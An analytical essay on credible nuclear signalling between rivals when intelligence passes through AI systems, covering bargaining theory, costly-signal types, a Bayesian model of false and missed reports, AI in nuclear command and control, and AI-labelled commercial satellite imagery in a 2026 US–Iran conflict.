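# Credible signalling between nuclear rivals when information passes through AI

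## How nuclear rivals signal, and where AI enters the path

Nuclear signalling is how nuclear-armed governments try to change what a rival believes about their intentions or capabilities. A signal can be a speech, an alliance treaty, a missile test or a flight of bombers to a base near the rival's border. Signals can threaten or reassure. A government in a crisis usually needs to do both, because it has to persuade its rival that it will fight over certain things but does not mean to attack first.

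Most of the theory of signalling dates from the Cold War, but a government's signal now often passes through AI intermediaries before it reaches the leader who has to decide what it means. These intermediaries are systems that collect, filter, translate, summarise or interpret information, and they work in an environment that also contains fabricated images, voices and reports.

### Why rivals need signals

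War destroys things that both sides value, so both would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fail to reach one. Part of the answer is private information, because each government knows its own resolve (its willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way) better than outsiders do.

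In Fearon's model, state A takes a share of whatever is in dispute, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B 0.1 if B is resolute and 0.4 if it is not, and A thinks the two equally likely. A resolute B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it will accept A taking up to 0.6. An irresolute B expects only 0.1 from war, so it will accept A taking up to 0.9. If A takes 0.6, there is no war and A keeps 0.6. If A takes 0.9, it has an even chance of keeping 0.9 and an even chance of a war worth 0.4 to it, for an average of 0.65. A rational A therefore takes 0.9 and accepts an even chance of a war that taking 0.6 would have avoided.

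B would like to prevent this by announcing that it is resolute. But an irresolute B would make the same announcement, since it would keep 0.4 of the prize instead of 0.1 if A believed it, so A learns nothing. Theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if making or breaking it carries no penalty. Fearon proved that in his model A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random), and that the risk of war does not change. Statements can still be credible when two governments deal with each other often enough for a reputation to form, and in some kinds of bargaining they can show a willingness to negotiate seriously.

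Fearon's main historical case, July 1914, shows that governments in a crisis have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to the ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany backed Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do. The British foreign secretary may not have grasped until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

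Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. In the example above, a cost of fighting of more than 0.5 is enough to make B prefer handing over the whole prize, and the damage to either side from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any prize. When each side can destroy the other, threatening to start a nuclear war means threatening suicide. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes how this problem troubled American policy from the 1950s. The United States had promised to defend allies around the world, and its rivals could reasonably suspect that a president would abandon an ally before sacrificing American cities. The promise lacked credibility, the degree to which the receiver believes the sender will carry out a threat or promise. Deterrence consists largely of influencing an enemy's view of one's intentions, and Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of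 Commitment*, thought communicating those intentions was the hardest part.

The defender benefits from the same arithmetic. If A's losses in a war would be a hundred times the value of the prize, a 1 per cent chance that B will fight is enough to cancel A's expected gain. States therefore often use nuclear signals to shift small probabilities, and a small error in how the receiver reads them can matter a good deal.

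### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes them as signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder adds that scholars now commonly call the two cheap talk and costly signals, but the terms match only loosely. A government chooses to send a costly signal, whereas an index is evidence that a state cannot easily manipulate and that exists whether or not anyone wants the rival to see it, such as the length of a runway or the number of aircraft a country builds in a year. Jervis also studied how governments try to manipulate indices, which is of more interest now that anyone can fabricate a photograph of a runway.

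A costly signal is one that a bluffer would find too expensive to send, or too expensive to go back on. Fearon's early list of methods includes building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country and creating domestic political costs that a leader pays if the announcement proves false. Two years later Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, reduced the list to two basic types:

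- Tying hands means making it costly to back down later. A president who promises on television to defend an ally pays nothing for the promise itself, but will pay with voters if the ally comes under attack and no help arrives. Fearon calls these audience costs.
- A sunk cost is one that the sender pays at the time, whatever happens afterwards. Mobilising an army uses up money even if the crisis ends the next morning.

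Real military moves tend to both cost money and make it harder to back down. Slantchev argues that scholars who looked only at the money spent on mobilisation were too quick to dismiss it as a signal, because they overlooked the second effect. Later steps depend on how much evidence each effect provides, which has to be calculated when choosing a signal.

Fearon's 1997 model has two main results. The first is that leaders never bluff with either type of signal, meaning that no leader sends a signal and then fails to respond to a challenge. The second is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon regarded the first result as a puzzle, since real governments do sometimes bluff. Reiter's objection is broader. On Reiter's reading of the record since 1945, leaders dread being stuck in the wrong war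 and try to keep their hands free. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty signed in that period contains language that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. When governments want to strengthen a threat, they prefer to sink costs. Reiter accepts that at least some ways of tying hands would work if leaders used them, so the disagreement with Fearon is mainly about what governments do. An analyst who assumes that a public promise binds the rival may therefore be giving it too much weight.

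Schelling had a different solution to the problem of the suicidal threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he defined brinkmanship as the "deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war" (Schelling 1980), a risk that the government creating it does not completely control. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to tip over a boat and drown everyone, but a passenger who starts rocking it is more persuasive, because it may tip over whether or not anyone decides that it should. A government cannot create this risk by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to act in a way that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. Small risks add up while the crisis lasts, so 1 per cent a week comes to about 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year, which gives the other side a reason to settle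 early. Schelling attributed the element of chance to false alarms, faulty information, faulty communication and misunderstanding, which are the parts of a decision that AI intermediaries affect. Reiter doubts that governments have ever practised brinkmanship on purpose, and finds that inadvertent war has almost never happened since 1945. If Reiter is right, an unreliable intermediary adds danger without adding any bargaining power that a government meant to have.

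All of this assumes that the receiver reads the signal roughly as the sender meant it, and Jervis spent much of his career studying why that often fails. In Snyder's summary, Jervis held that leaders tend to see what they expect to see, based on remembered history, analogies and routine scripts. They overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm it causes, and underestimate how far it is reacting to their own actions. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis added that the more ambiguous the data, the more a person's existing theory shapes the interpretation. Most crisis signals are ambiguous. But real conflicts of interest often exist alongside misperceptions, and a leader who has learned to discount threats can also make mistakes, so Jervis did not conclude that states should simply be conciliatory.

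### One signal, from runway to leader

Suppose a government sends six bombers to an ally's air base to signal to a nuclear-armed rival that it will defend the ally. The path in the table is a simplified composite because the real arrangements are secret and differ between countries.

| Step | What happens | Where AI may come in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and public sources | Satellites and radars detect the aircraft. Local people post photographs. The sending government issues a statement. | Forgers can use AI to add false images, voices or documents. |
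| Collection | The rival's intelligence agencies gather images, intercepted messages, posts and press reports. | Software searches and filters the material. |
| Sorting and fusion | The agencies match the pieces to one another and discard what looks irrelevant. | Image-recognition software identifies the aircraft, language software translates the statement, and fusion software merges sensor tracks into a single picture. |
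| Written report | An analyst sets out what has arrived and what it probably means. | A language model drafts or shortens the text. |
| Briefing | An official gives the leader the main points in a few minutes. | A decision-support system, meaning software that gives assessments or recommended actions to a human who decides, supplies options. |
| Decision | The leader responds or does nothing. | The leader may put questions to an AI system, but makes the choice. |

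The signal can go wrong at three points along this path. First, someone can forge it before it is collected. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered, and a deepfake is a realistic example that falsely depicts a real person or event. A faked photograph of crews loading nuclear weapons onto the bombers could make a limited warning look like preparation for an attack. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that adversaries could fabricate crisis statements by senior leaders, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the indicators on which warning depends. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes how a third party could attack a state's nuclear command systems under a false flag, so that the victim mistakes the attack for the start of its rival's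 first strike. Collecting from several sources gives some protection, because someone who can plant a photograph on social media usually cannot also make six false aircraft appear on the rival's own radar.

Processing is the second weak point, because a report can be wrong even when the bombers are real and the statement is authentic. Image-recognition software may mistake one type of aircraft for another. A summary may include the arrival of six bombers but omit the details that made the signal costly, such as the tanker aircraft, the spare engines and the president's televised promise. A costly signal persuades only if the leader receiving it learns what made it costly. Translation can also weaken a signal. Russia's 1914 warning that it would not be able to tolerate certain acts would lose most of its force in a digest that read "Russia objects".

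Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries most that a small mistake by one model will become an input to the next, and that the last person in the chain will see a confident assessment with no trace of the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes people less likely to catch the error, particularly when time is short. AI systems also have little relevant history to learn from, which better models would not change. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that few nuclear crises have happened, so a system has to learn from peacetime or other kinds of crisis and may misjudge how governments behave in a nuclear one.

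The third place is interpretation, where a leader who receives an accurate report may still take the deployment for a bluff or the first stage of an attack. Johnson uses "inadvertent escalation" for cases where one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers important. For example, the sender may see the air base as an ordinary stop on a rotation, while the rival sees it as the place from which an attack would begin. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational habits affect which indicators people treat as credible, and so expects political leaders and intelligence agencies within one government to interpret the same signal differently. Allies also interpret signals, and *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) gives the example of a state that tries to reassure an ally but alarms it, because the ally concludes that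 the danger must be greater than it had thought. An AI system that assesses the rival's motives adds another interpretation, and its users may not know its biases.

One well-known false alarm involved, or nearly involved, both of the last two kinds of error. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The system had misread sunlight passing through clouds. By Messmer's account the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, knew that the system was new and little tested, and did not report an attack. Petrov's expectations about how a war would start helped him reject a false warning, but Jervis blamed the same sort of expectations for many errors, and in another case they could have led an officer to dismiss a real warning.

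### What AI does in warning and intelligence now

Public information about this is patchy and mostly American. NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) covers the people, sensors and links that warn of attack and carry orders. US doctrine distinguishes it from NC2 (nuclear command and control), which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, including planning, monitoring the situation and making the decision. NC3 is the means of doing those things. Its boundary is hard to draw. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them or could.

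Early warning has long used automation. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI, in which the same input always gives the same output, to identify a launch and its trajectory from space or ground sensors. Human operators then check the result. They also describe a newer system called Pathfinder at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Pathfinder combines previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Their source is a 2021 news article, so it is weak evidence about the current system. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes existing American early warning as semi-automated, and treats as a possibility AI that would improve how the system processes, verifies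 and presents information. Messmer thinks such AI could give leaders more time to decide, but could also produce false positives that operators have trouble questioning.

Experts disagree about how far AI has entered NC3. Mishra and Reiner write that narrow AI tools, each with one limited function, already support it through monitoring, detection, translation and predicting equipment failures. Several of their other examples, including software that would scan diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension, seem to be possibilities rather than deployments. Shanahan, also writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI. AI has been in NC3 for a long time if the term includes decades-old rules for classifying a missile's trajectory, but there is much less public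 evidence of modern machine learning there.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, as Mishra and Reiner observe. But in the 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, General Anthony Cotton wrote of opportunities to move toward "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This suggests an intention to integrate AI. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has since listed AI integration among the tasks of nuclear modernisation, according to Defense Daily's report *STRATCOM*.

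AI is used more widely outside NC3, in ordinary intelligence and planning, and that use is better documented. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June 2026 that nuclear applications were clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon, although some work continued, such as on cybersecurity for NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. The same month, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) drew on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is increasingly entering systems meant to predict a nuclear launch, which officials call "left of launch" work. The article is openly critical of the programme, and contracts are better evidence of what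 an agency wants to buy than of what works. Such prediction would still directly affect signalling, because a bomber deployment meant as a warning is also the kind of evidence that a system looking for early signs of attack would pick up.

Most nuclear-armed states have policies that require human judgement and authorisation for a nuclear launch, according to Mishra and Reiner, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can keep that pledge while AI shapes nearly everything its leader reads before deciding. Shanahan worries that the leader may not know this has happened, because text from a language model can pass unlabelled into a broader assessment and from there into nuclear planning. Shanahan wants American leaders to insist, at a minimum, on explicit disclosure whenever anyone has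 used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

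## Choosing a signal that survives an AI-filtered channel

A government can choose which signal to send, how much to sacrifice or risk by sending it, and how many separate routes to use to reach the rival's leader, but it can't control the software the rival uses to interpret its signals. It can compare its options by roughly estimating how much each signal should change the leader's mind, given that some signals go missing and some false reports get through.

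### Estimating what a signal is worth

The receiver in this calculation wants to know whether the sender is resolute. Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, lists costly signalling among five reasons to listen to someone who is openly trying to change one's beliefs. It works only if resolute senders use the signal more often than irresolute ones. Four probabilities matter:

- p is the chance that a resolute sender sends the signal.
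- q is the chance that an irresolute sender sends it.
- a is the chance that a report of the signal reaches the leader if the sender sent it.
- g is the chance that such a report reaches the leader if the sender did not send it.

Forgery and machine errors raise g, and a filter that discards a real signal as unimportant lowers a.

A report about a resolute sender can come about in two ways. Either the sender sent the signal and the channel passed it on, which has probability pa, or the sender did nothing and the channel produced a report anyway, which has probability (1 − p)g. The same reasoning applies to an irresolute sender, with q in place of p. Dividing one total by the other gives the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the sender is resolute than if it is not:

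likelihood ratio = [pa + (1 − p)g] / [qa + (1 − q)g]

To update a belief, the receiver turns it into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and turns the result back into a probability. A prior belief of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25, so a likelihood ratio of 8 gives new odds of 2, or a belief of 67 per cent.

The table uses illustrative values of p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and a prior of 20 per cent, because too few nuclear crises have happened for anyone to measure the real values.

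| Channel | a | g | Likelihood ratio of a report | Belief after a report | Belief after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 67% | 5% |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.01 | 7.3 | 65% | 6% |
| Many false reports | 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 42% | 6% |
| Many missed signals | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 63% | 14% |

False reports do so much harm because, on these assumptions, most senders are irresolute and send nothing. In 1,000 cases, 200 senders are resolute and 800 are not. When g is 0.2, the leader receives 160 reports about resolute senders and 220 about irresolute ones, and 144 of those 220 describe a signal that nobody sent.

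The formula assumes that false reports are equally likely from resolute and irresolute senders. This may overstate a report's credibility, since an irresolute government has a motive to forge evidence of resolve. If g is 0.01 for resolute senders but 0.2 for irresolute ones, the belief after a report is 41 per cent, almost as low as when everyone's reports are unreliable.

### Independent and copied reports

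Suppose a second report arrives through a channel with the same error rates (a = 0.95, g = 0.2), and the two channels make their errors independently. Both channels will report a signal with probability 0.90 if one was sent, but only 0.04 if none was. The second report therefore raises the likelihood ratio from 2.9 to 5.8 and the belief that the sender is resolute from 42 to 59 per cent. Squaring 2.9 would give 8.5, which is more than a perfect channel can provide. Both reports concern the same signal, and an irresolute sender may really have sent it, so no number of reports can push the ratio above p/q, which is 8 here.

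A second report copied from the same source as the first adds no evidence, so the belief should stay at 42 per cent. Copying can be hard to notice. Two agencies may buy different photographs but run the same recognition software on them, and so share its mistakes. A language model that summarises fifty articles may treat them as fifty pieces of evidence when all rely on one social media post.

The sender should also consider which traces the receiver expects. If the receiver expects a real bomber deployment to produce two independent reports and only one arrives, its belief falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. A government that really deploys bombers could therefore look weaker if its rival's filters drop half of the evidence.

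### When no report arrives

Missed signals barely change how informative a report is, but they make silence less informative. If the channel misses half of all signals (a = 0.5, g = 0.01), a report still raises the belief that the sender is resolute from 20 to 63 per cent. Silence lowers that belief only to 14 per cent. In a perfect channel, silence would lower it to 5 per cent, because a resolute sender would probably have sent something.

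Missed signals sometimes help an irresolute defender. A challenger that would go ahead if it put the chance of resistance below 10 per cent will do so after silence in the perfect channel, but will hold back after silence in the bad one, because the defender may have sent a signal that was missed. But missed signals also weaken reassurance. A government may keep its bombers at home to show that it is not preparing an attack, but the absence of detected movements is weak evidence of restraint if the rival would have missed half of all bomber movements.

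### Four kinds of cost

Cost keeps q below p. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, divides the costs of signals into four kinds. Two are Fearon's tying hands and sunk costs. The other two, installment costs and reducible costs, come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by the political scientist Kai Quek. Quek noticed that a sender can incur a cost now or later, and that the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word. Fearon's pair covers only two of these four combinations.

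| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Nuclear example | Credibility score at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it backs down | A televised promise to defend an ally | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building a nuclear base in the ally's territory | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Guarding and maintaining that base for decades | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
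| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it carries out the threat | Evacuating families from a base that may come under attack | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

CSET's examples concern AI policy. For instance, it counts tools that track the AI chips in data centres as an installment cost, because someone has to keep running them. But its general definition of a costly signal, a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down, does not cover sunk or installment costs.

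Installment costs can be large. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for storing American nuclear weapons at existing airbases in Europe at $384 million in total, and the running cost of one base with 20 warheads at about $260 million a year. The second figure is rough because it spreads the cost of the whole American arsenal evenly over its warheads. The receiver also has to guess whether the sender will keep paying. A sunk cost avoids that problem because the sender can't recover it.

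Reducible costs work by lowering what a state would lose if it carried out its threat. A state that has bought ammunition, built shelters or moved civilians away from the border has less to lose by fighting. Raising taxes for defence can have a similar effect, since voters who resent the tax may forgive the government if war comes. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for more forces and started a civil defence programme with fallout shelters. These measures seem to have impressed Moscow, which puzzled Jervis because, he pointed out, they were cheap and hardly improved the American military position. Quek uses reducible costs to explain their apparent effect.

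The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better example because there is evidence of what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had read. Kennedy announced on 22 October that the United States was evacuating the families of its personnel at Guantánamo Bay. Four days later Khrushchev decided to write a letter proposing a peaceful settlement. According to the historians whom Quek cites, he had just received three pieces of intelligence: an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, a move of US forces to DEFCON 2 (one step below the highest level of readiness), and a journalist's leak that Washington was about to intervene in Cuba. Nobody can separate the effects of the three, so the case is weak evidence for reducible costs in particular. It does show how easily an intermediary could weaken such a signal, since software that searches for missiles, ships and aircraft may well miss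 an order to hospitals.

Quek also tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about an unnamed country that threatened war over territory, in a version where the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings. A low cost made a threat more credible than one with no cost only when the cost was reducible. Compared with no cost, a high cost clearly raised credibility for sunk and reducible costs, raised it a little for tying hands, and made no statistically significant difference for installment costs.

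Comparing the rows is a problem because the free threats' average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, even though these threats were the same in substance in all four experiments. For every mechanism except reducible costs, wording alone seems to have changed scores more than a high cost did. Comparisons within each row are safer, but they still come from members of the public reading about abstract countries, though Quek mentions another study in which elite respondents reacted to costly signals much as the public did.

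An earlier experiment by Quek is more discouraging for senders. Players in a bargaining game were more likely to pay for a signal when the experimenter had made them resolute, so the signal was informative. But receivers were just as likely to give way without it. A sender therefore cannot count on a receiver drawing the conclusion that the likelihood ratio supports.

### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

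The value of a public threat depends on whether leaders suffer at home for making threats they do not carry out. If they do, bluffers will keep quiet and q will be low; otherwise, bluffers will threaten almost as freely as resolute leaders. If q is 0.5 rather than 0.1, a public threat raises the receiver's belief only from 20 to 29 per cent even in a perfect channel, and better authentication of the statement cannot raise it further.

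In a 1994 article that made the case for audience costs, Fearon argued that leaders who answer to voters should be more believable and win more of their crises. Fearon also warned that two leaders may both commit themselves in public before either learns how resolute the other is, and then have to fight.

The best-known attack on audience cost theory is Snyder and Borghard (2011). *The Cost of Empty Threats* examines crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and finds hardly any sign of audience costs. Part of its explanation is that most threats are vague about what would trigger a response and what the response would be, because leaders want to learn about the opponent before committing themselves. Leaders who retreat can then claim that the opponent's act was not the kind they had warned about, or that a boycott or a larger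 defence budget counts as the promised response. An earlier comparison of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the government did not already have.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished its leader for backing down from a threat to fight. Where audience costs did appear, the public was already hawkish and had often pushed the leader into making the threat, so it is hard to tell whether people were punishing the leader for bluffing or for being weak. They add that a country's reputation can suffer when it fails to resist a challenge, whether or not its leader made a threat.

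For signalling between rivals, their most damaging argument is that authoritarian leaders do not understand democratic audience costs in the way the theory requires. Even a real constraint cannot make a threat more credible if the receiver does not believe in it. AI might also cause the opposite error. Fearon's article had more than 400 references in scholarly journals by 2011, and a language model trained on that literature might give its user an assessment that a public threat binds the rival when the rival's own leaders think they have left themselves a way out.

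Defenders of audience costs reasonably reply that leaders who expect punishment for empty threats will avoid making them, so historians will find few punished leaders. There are also some apparent cases of such punishment. Albert Wolf, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that audience costs played a critical part in the fall of Ehud Olmert's government in Israel after it failed to deliver on its threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But Wolf notes that Americans largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" over Syrian chemical weapons.

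The historical evidence seems to favour the critics on how often leaders tie their hands, as Reiter also concludes. It is less decisive on what happens to leaders who make an unmistakable threat and then abandon it, because so few do so. A sender who wants a public statement to carry weight should therefore leave out the usual loopholes and expect to lose the freedom they provide. The wording then has to survive translation and summary. If a summary drops a loophole, the sender appears to have made a commitment it never made. A summary that leaves out the commitment itself means the sender has given up its freedom without influencing its rival.

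### Comparing the options

The table applies these points to five common signals. The entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Signal | Cost | Ease of forgery | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Little at the time. Scholars dispute the later political cost. | Anyone can fake a clip, but the receiver can check it against the official record. | Very high, including to allies and voters | Moderate if the wording is vague, poor if it is precise |
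| Private message | Very little, unless it leaks | Hard on a secure link between governments, easier through a go-between | Limited to the people who handle it | Good, since a leader can drop the matter without public embarrassment |
| Force movement | Money, wear on equipment and exposure to attack | Easy for one photograph, hard for a full set of radar, radio and satellite traces | High and rising | Good for aircraft, slower for ships and troops |
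| Alert | Strain on crews and a greater risk of accidents | Easy for a document or an intercepted order, harder for the physical activity | Partial, because the rival may see activity but not the orders behind it | Quick to order, but the rival may not notice or believe it |
| Weapons test | A missile, its preparation and diplomatic protest | Hard, because the rival's own sensors can usually detect a launch or an explosion | High for a state with such sensors | None once it has taken place |

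A public statement usually has a high a and, if the receiver checks the official source, a low g. Its weakness is q, since talking is easy. A private message has the same weakness and lacks even the disputed audience cost of a public statement, but it can explain exactly what the sender wants. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports that many scholars expect public threats to be more credible, while others think private ones are equally credible or more so.

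Force movements and alerts have a lower q because they cost more and carry more risk. But a state about to strike first would probably raise its alert level too, so the receiver needs separate likelihood ratios for resolve and for an impending attack. A private message explaining the alert adds little evidence of resolve but may ease fears of an attack, provided the message and news of the alert reach the same leader at about the same time.

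A signal that the sender can cancel without penalty is less credible, because a bluffer could send it too. An automated launch system would be the extreme case of giving up reversibility for credibility. Measures with reducible costs, such as shelters and evacuations, look attractive by comparison because they make a threat more believable without forcing anyone to carry it out. But a rival that already fears an attack will notice that they also resemble preparations for war.

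### Force movements in public view

In early 2026 Chinese companies showed how much easier AI and commercial data have made it to see military forces. MizarVision, a Hangzhou company, began posting annotated satellite images on social media of the American build-up in the Middle East before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, in what Washington called Operation Epic Fury. According to Euronews' *منصة صينية تكشف التحركات العسكرية* (2026), the company was founded in 2021, has fewer than 200 employees and owns no satellites. Its software finds military equipment in other companies' images, identifies the type and records it in a searchable database. By 1 March the company had catalogued about 2,500 items of American equipment.

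According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, MizarVision published images on 26 February of the two American aircraft carriers in the region and of fighters, tankers and transports at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The next day, about 24 hours before the attack began, MizarVision reported seven F-22 fighters parked at Ovda air base in Israel and four more on the runway. FlightGlobal also reported that MizarVision combined satellite images with flight-tracking data to follow a patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the area where one of the carriers was operating. Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Chinese military released images of the build-up as well.

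Jing'an Technology, also from Hangzhou, made bolder claims. In posts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, it said it had located more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military-related movements in a few days around the start of February. It then released, and later deleted, what it called a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers communicating. American officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that Chinese companies could intercept such communications. Some analysts thought the companies were exaggerating in general, and pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president had taken Beijing by surprise.

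Iran had no nuclear weapons and the build-up ended in war, so this was not signalling between nuclear rivals. Nuclear-armed states already watch each other with their own satellites, so MizarVision may have told them little. But its methods would also work on bombers sent to an ally's base, and they change how force movements work as a signal in several ways.

Military movements are easier to see than they were, so a rival is more likely to notice them. Chinese state media have said that satellites run by the Chinese operator Chang Guang can revisit any location up to 40 times a day, or about every 36 minutes on average, according to a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Another Chinese company is aiming for more than eight visits a day, with average gaps of less than three hours. A state may therefore no longer need to announce a deployment to be sure that it attracts attention.

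The same visibility makes a quiet deployment difficult. A government might want one rival to notice its bombers without its own public or the rival's finding out. If a company publishes the photographs, both leaders come under pressure to respond, and a signal the sender meant as a sunk cost may start to tie its hands. Governments have limited power to prevent this. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that the Trump administration asked American imagery companies in April to withhold pictures of the Middle East, and that Planet Labs restricted access to images going back to 9 March. After the US imposed sanctions on MizarVision, the company used them in a recruitment advertisement.

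Outsiders also supply the labels, which can include their own interpretations. When MizarVision captioned the patrol aircraft's flight, it wrote that the aircraft was probably protecting the carrier. Its photographs of Diego Garcia appeared while Britain was still refusing to let the United States use the island for strikes on Iran, and a viewer could easily have taken them as proof that Britain had agreed. The labels can also misidentify the objects. Tanner tested nine general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier in *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model* (2026) and found that they were much better at counting aircraft in satellite images than at identifying the type. MizarVision's software is more specialised, so its error rate may be very different.

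The dispute over where MizarVision got its pictures shows how hard it is to recognise copied reports. The company does not name its suppliers. Hu Bo, a maritime strategy scholar at Peking University, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the images came from American and European satellites, citing their resolution and public data on satellite orbits. The House Select Committee on China pointed to Airbus after checking when four of its satellites had the right position, a suitable camera angle and enough daylight. This shows that Airbus could have taken the pictures but does not prove that it did. As Pekingnology noted, the committee's letter also cited Hu, so the two findings are not entirely independent. Vantor, an American imagery company, told FlightGlobal that it does not sell to Chinese entities, and Planet Labs told the Inquirer that the wartime images were not from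 its satellites.

An intelligence agency that compared a MizarVision post with a Western company's photograph might therefore have been looking at the same picture twice. Aris (2026) writes in *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* that the magazine *Aviation Week* confirmed what one of MizarVision's images showed. If the magazine's staff examined the same image, they checked its labels but did not provide a second observation of the aircraft.

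Visibility also carries a more direct risk, because a rival can attack a force that it can see. Iran struck more than two dozen American bases, hitting early-warning systems first and then aircraft and buildings, according to an Associated Press analysis carried in ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026). It is less clear how much the published images helped. FlightGlobal found that Iran had struck several of the sites in MizarVision's posts but could not tell whether Iran had used the posts. IBTimes UK cites a later report that the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran was using the company's data to plan strikes.

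The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the sanctions, dated 8 May, distinguishes publishing images from supplying them. It accuses MizarVision of publishing images of American military activity, The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang of collecting images to meet Iranian requests. In December, Shilov's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (2026) reported that Chang Guang had trained its own system to recognise military targets with only 16 Nvidia processors before selling Iran a satellite that Iran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. An attacker may not need specialised software. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked group had used its Claude model to try to target American naval forces.

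Senders can use this monitoring to inform or to mislead. In late 2021 and early 2022, Washington released commercial satellite images of Russian troops around Ukraine to persuade European governments that an invasion was coming. Images from its spy satellites would have revealed what those satellites could do. A government could likewise publish images of its own deployment. When American B-2 bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, another group of B-2s flew west over the Pacific to deceive people following flight-tracking data, while the real force flew east. Observers correctly reported the westward flight but misunderstood its purpose. In the calculation, a decoy raises q without changing g, so better sensors don't protect against it.

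### Will senders turn to larger signals?

If filters and forgeries make small signals unreliable, governments might compensate with larger and riskier ones. This idea has some support from Quek's experiments, where low-cost signals were mostly no better than free ones. A sender who fears looking half-hearted therefore has a reason to send a costly one.

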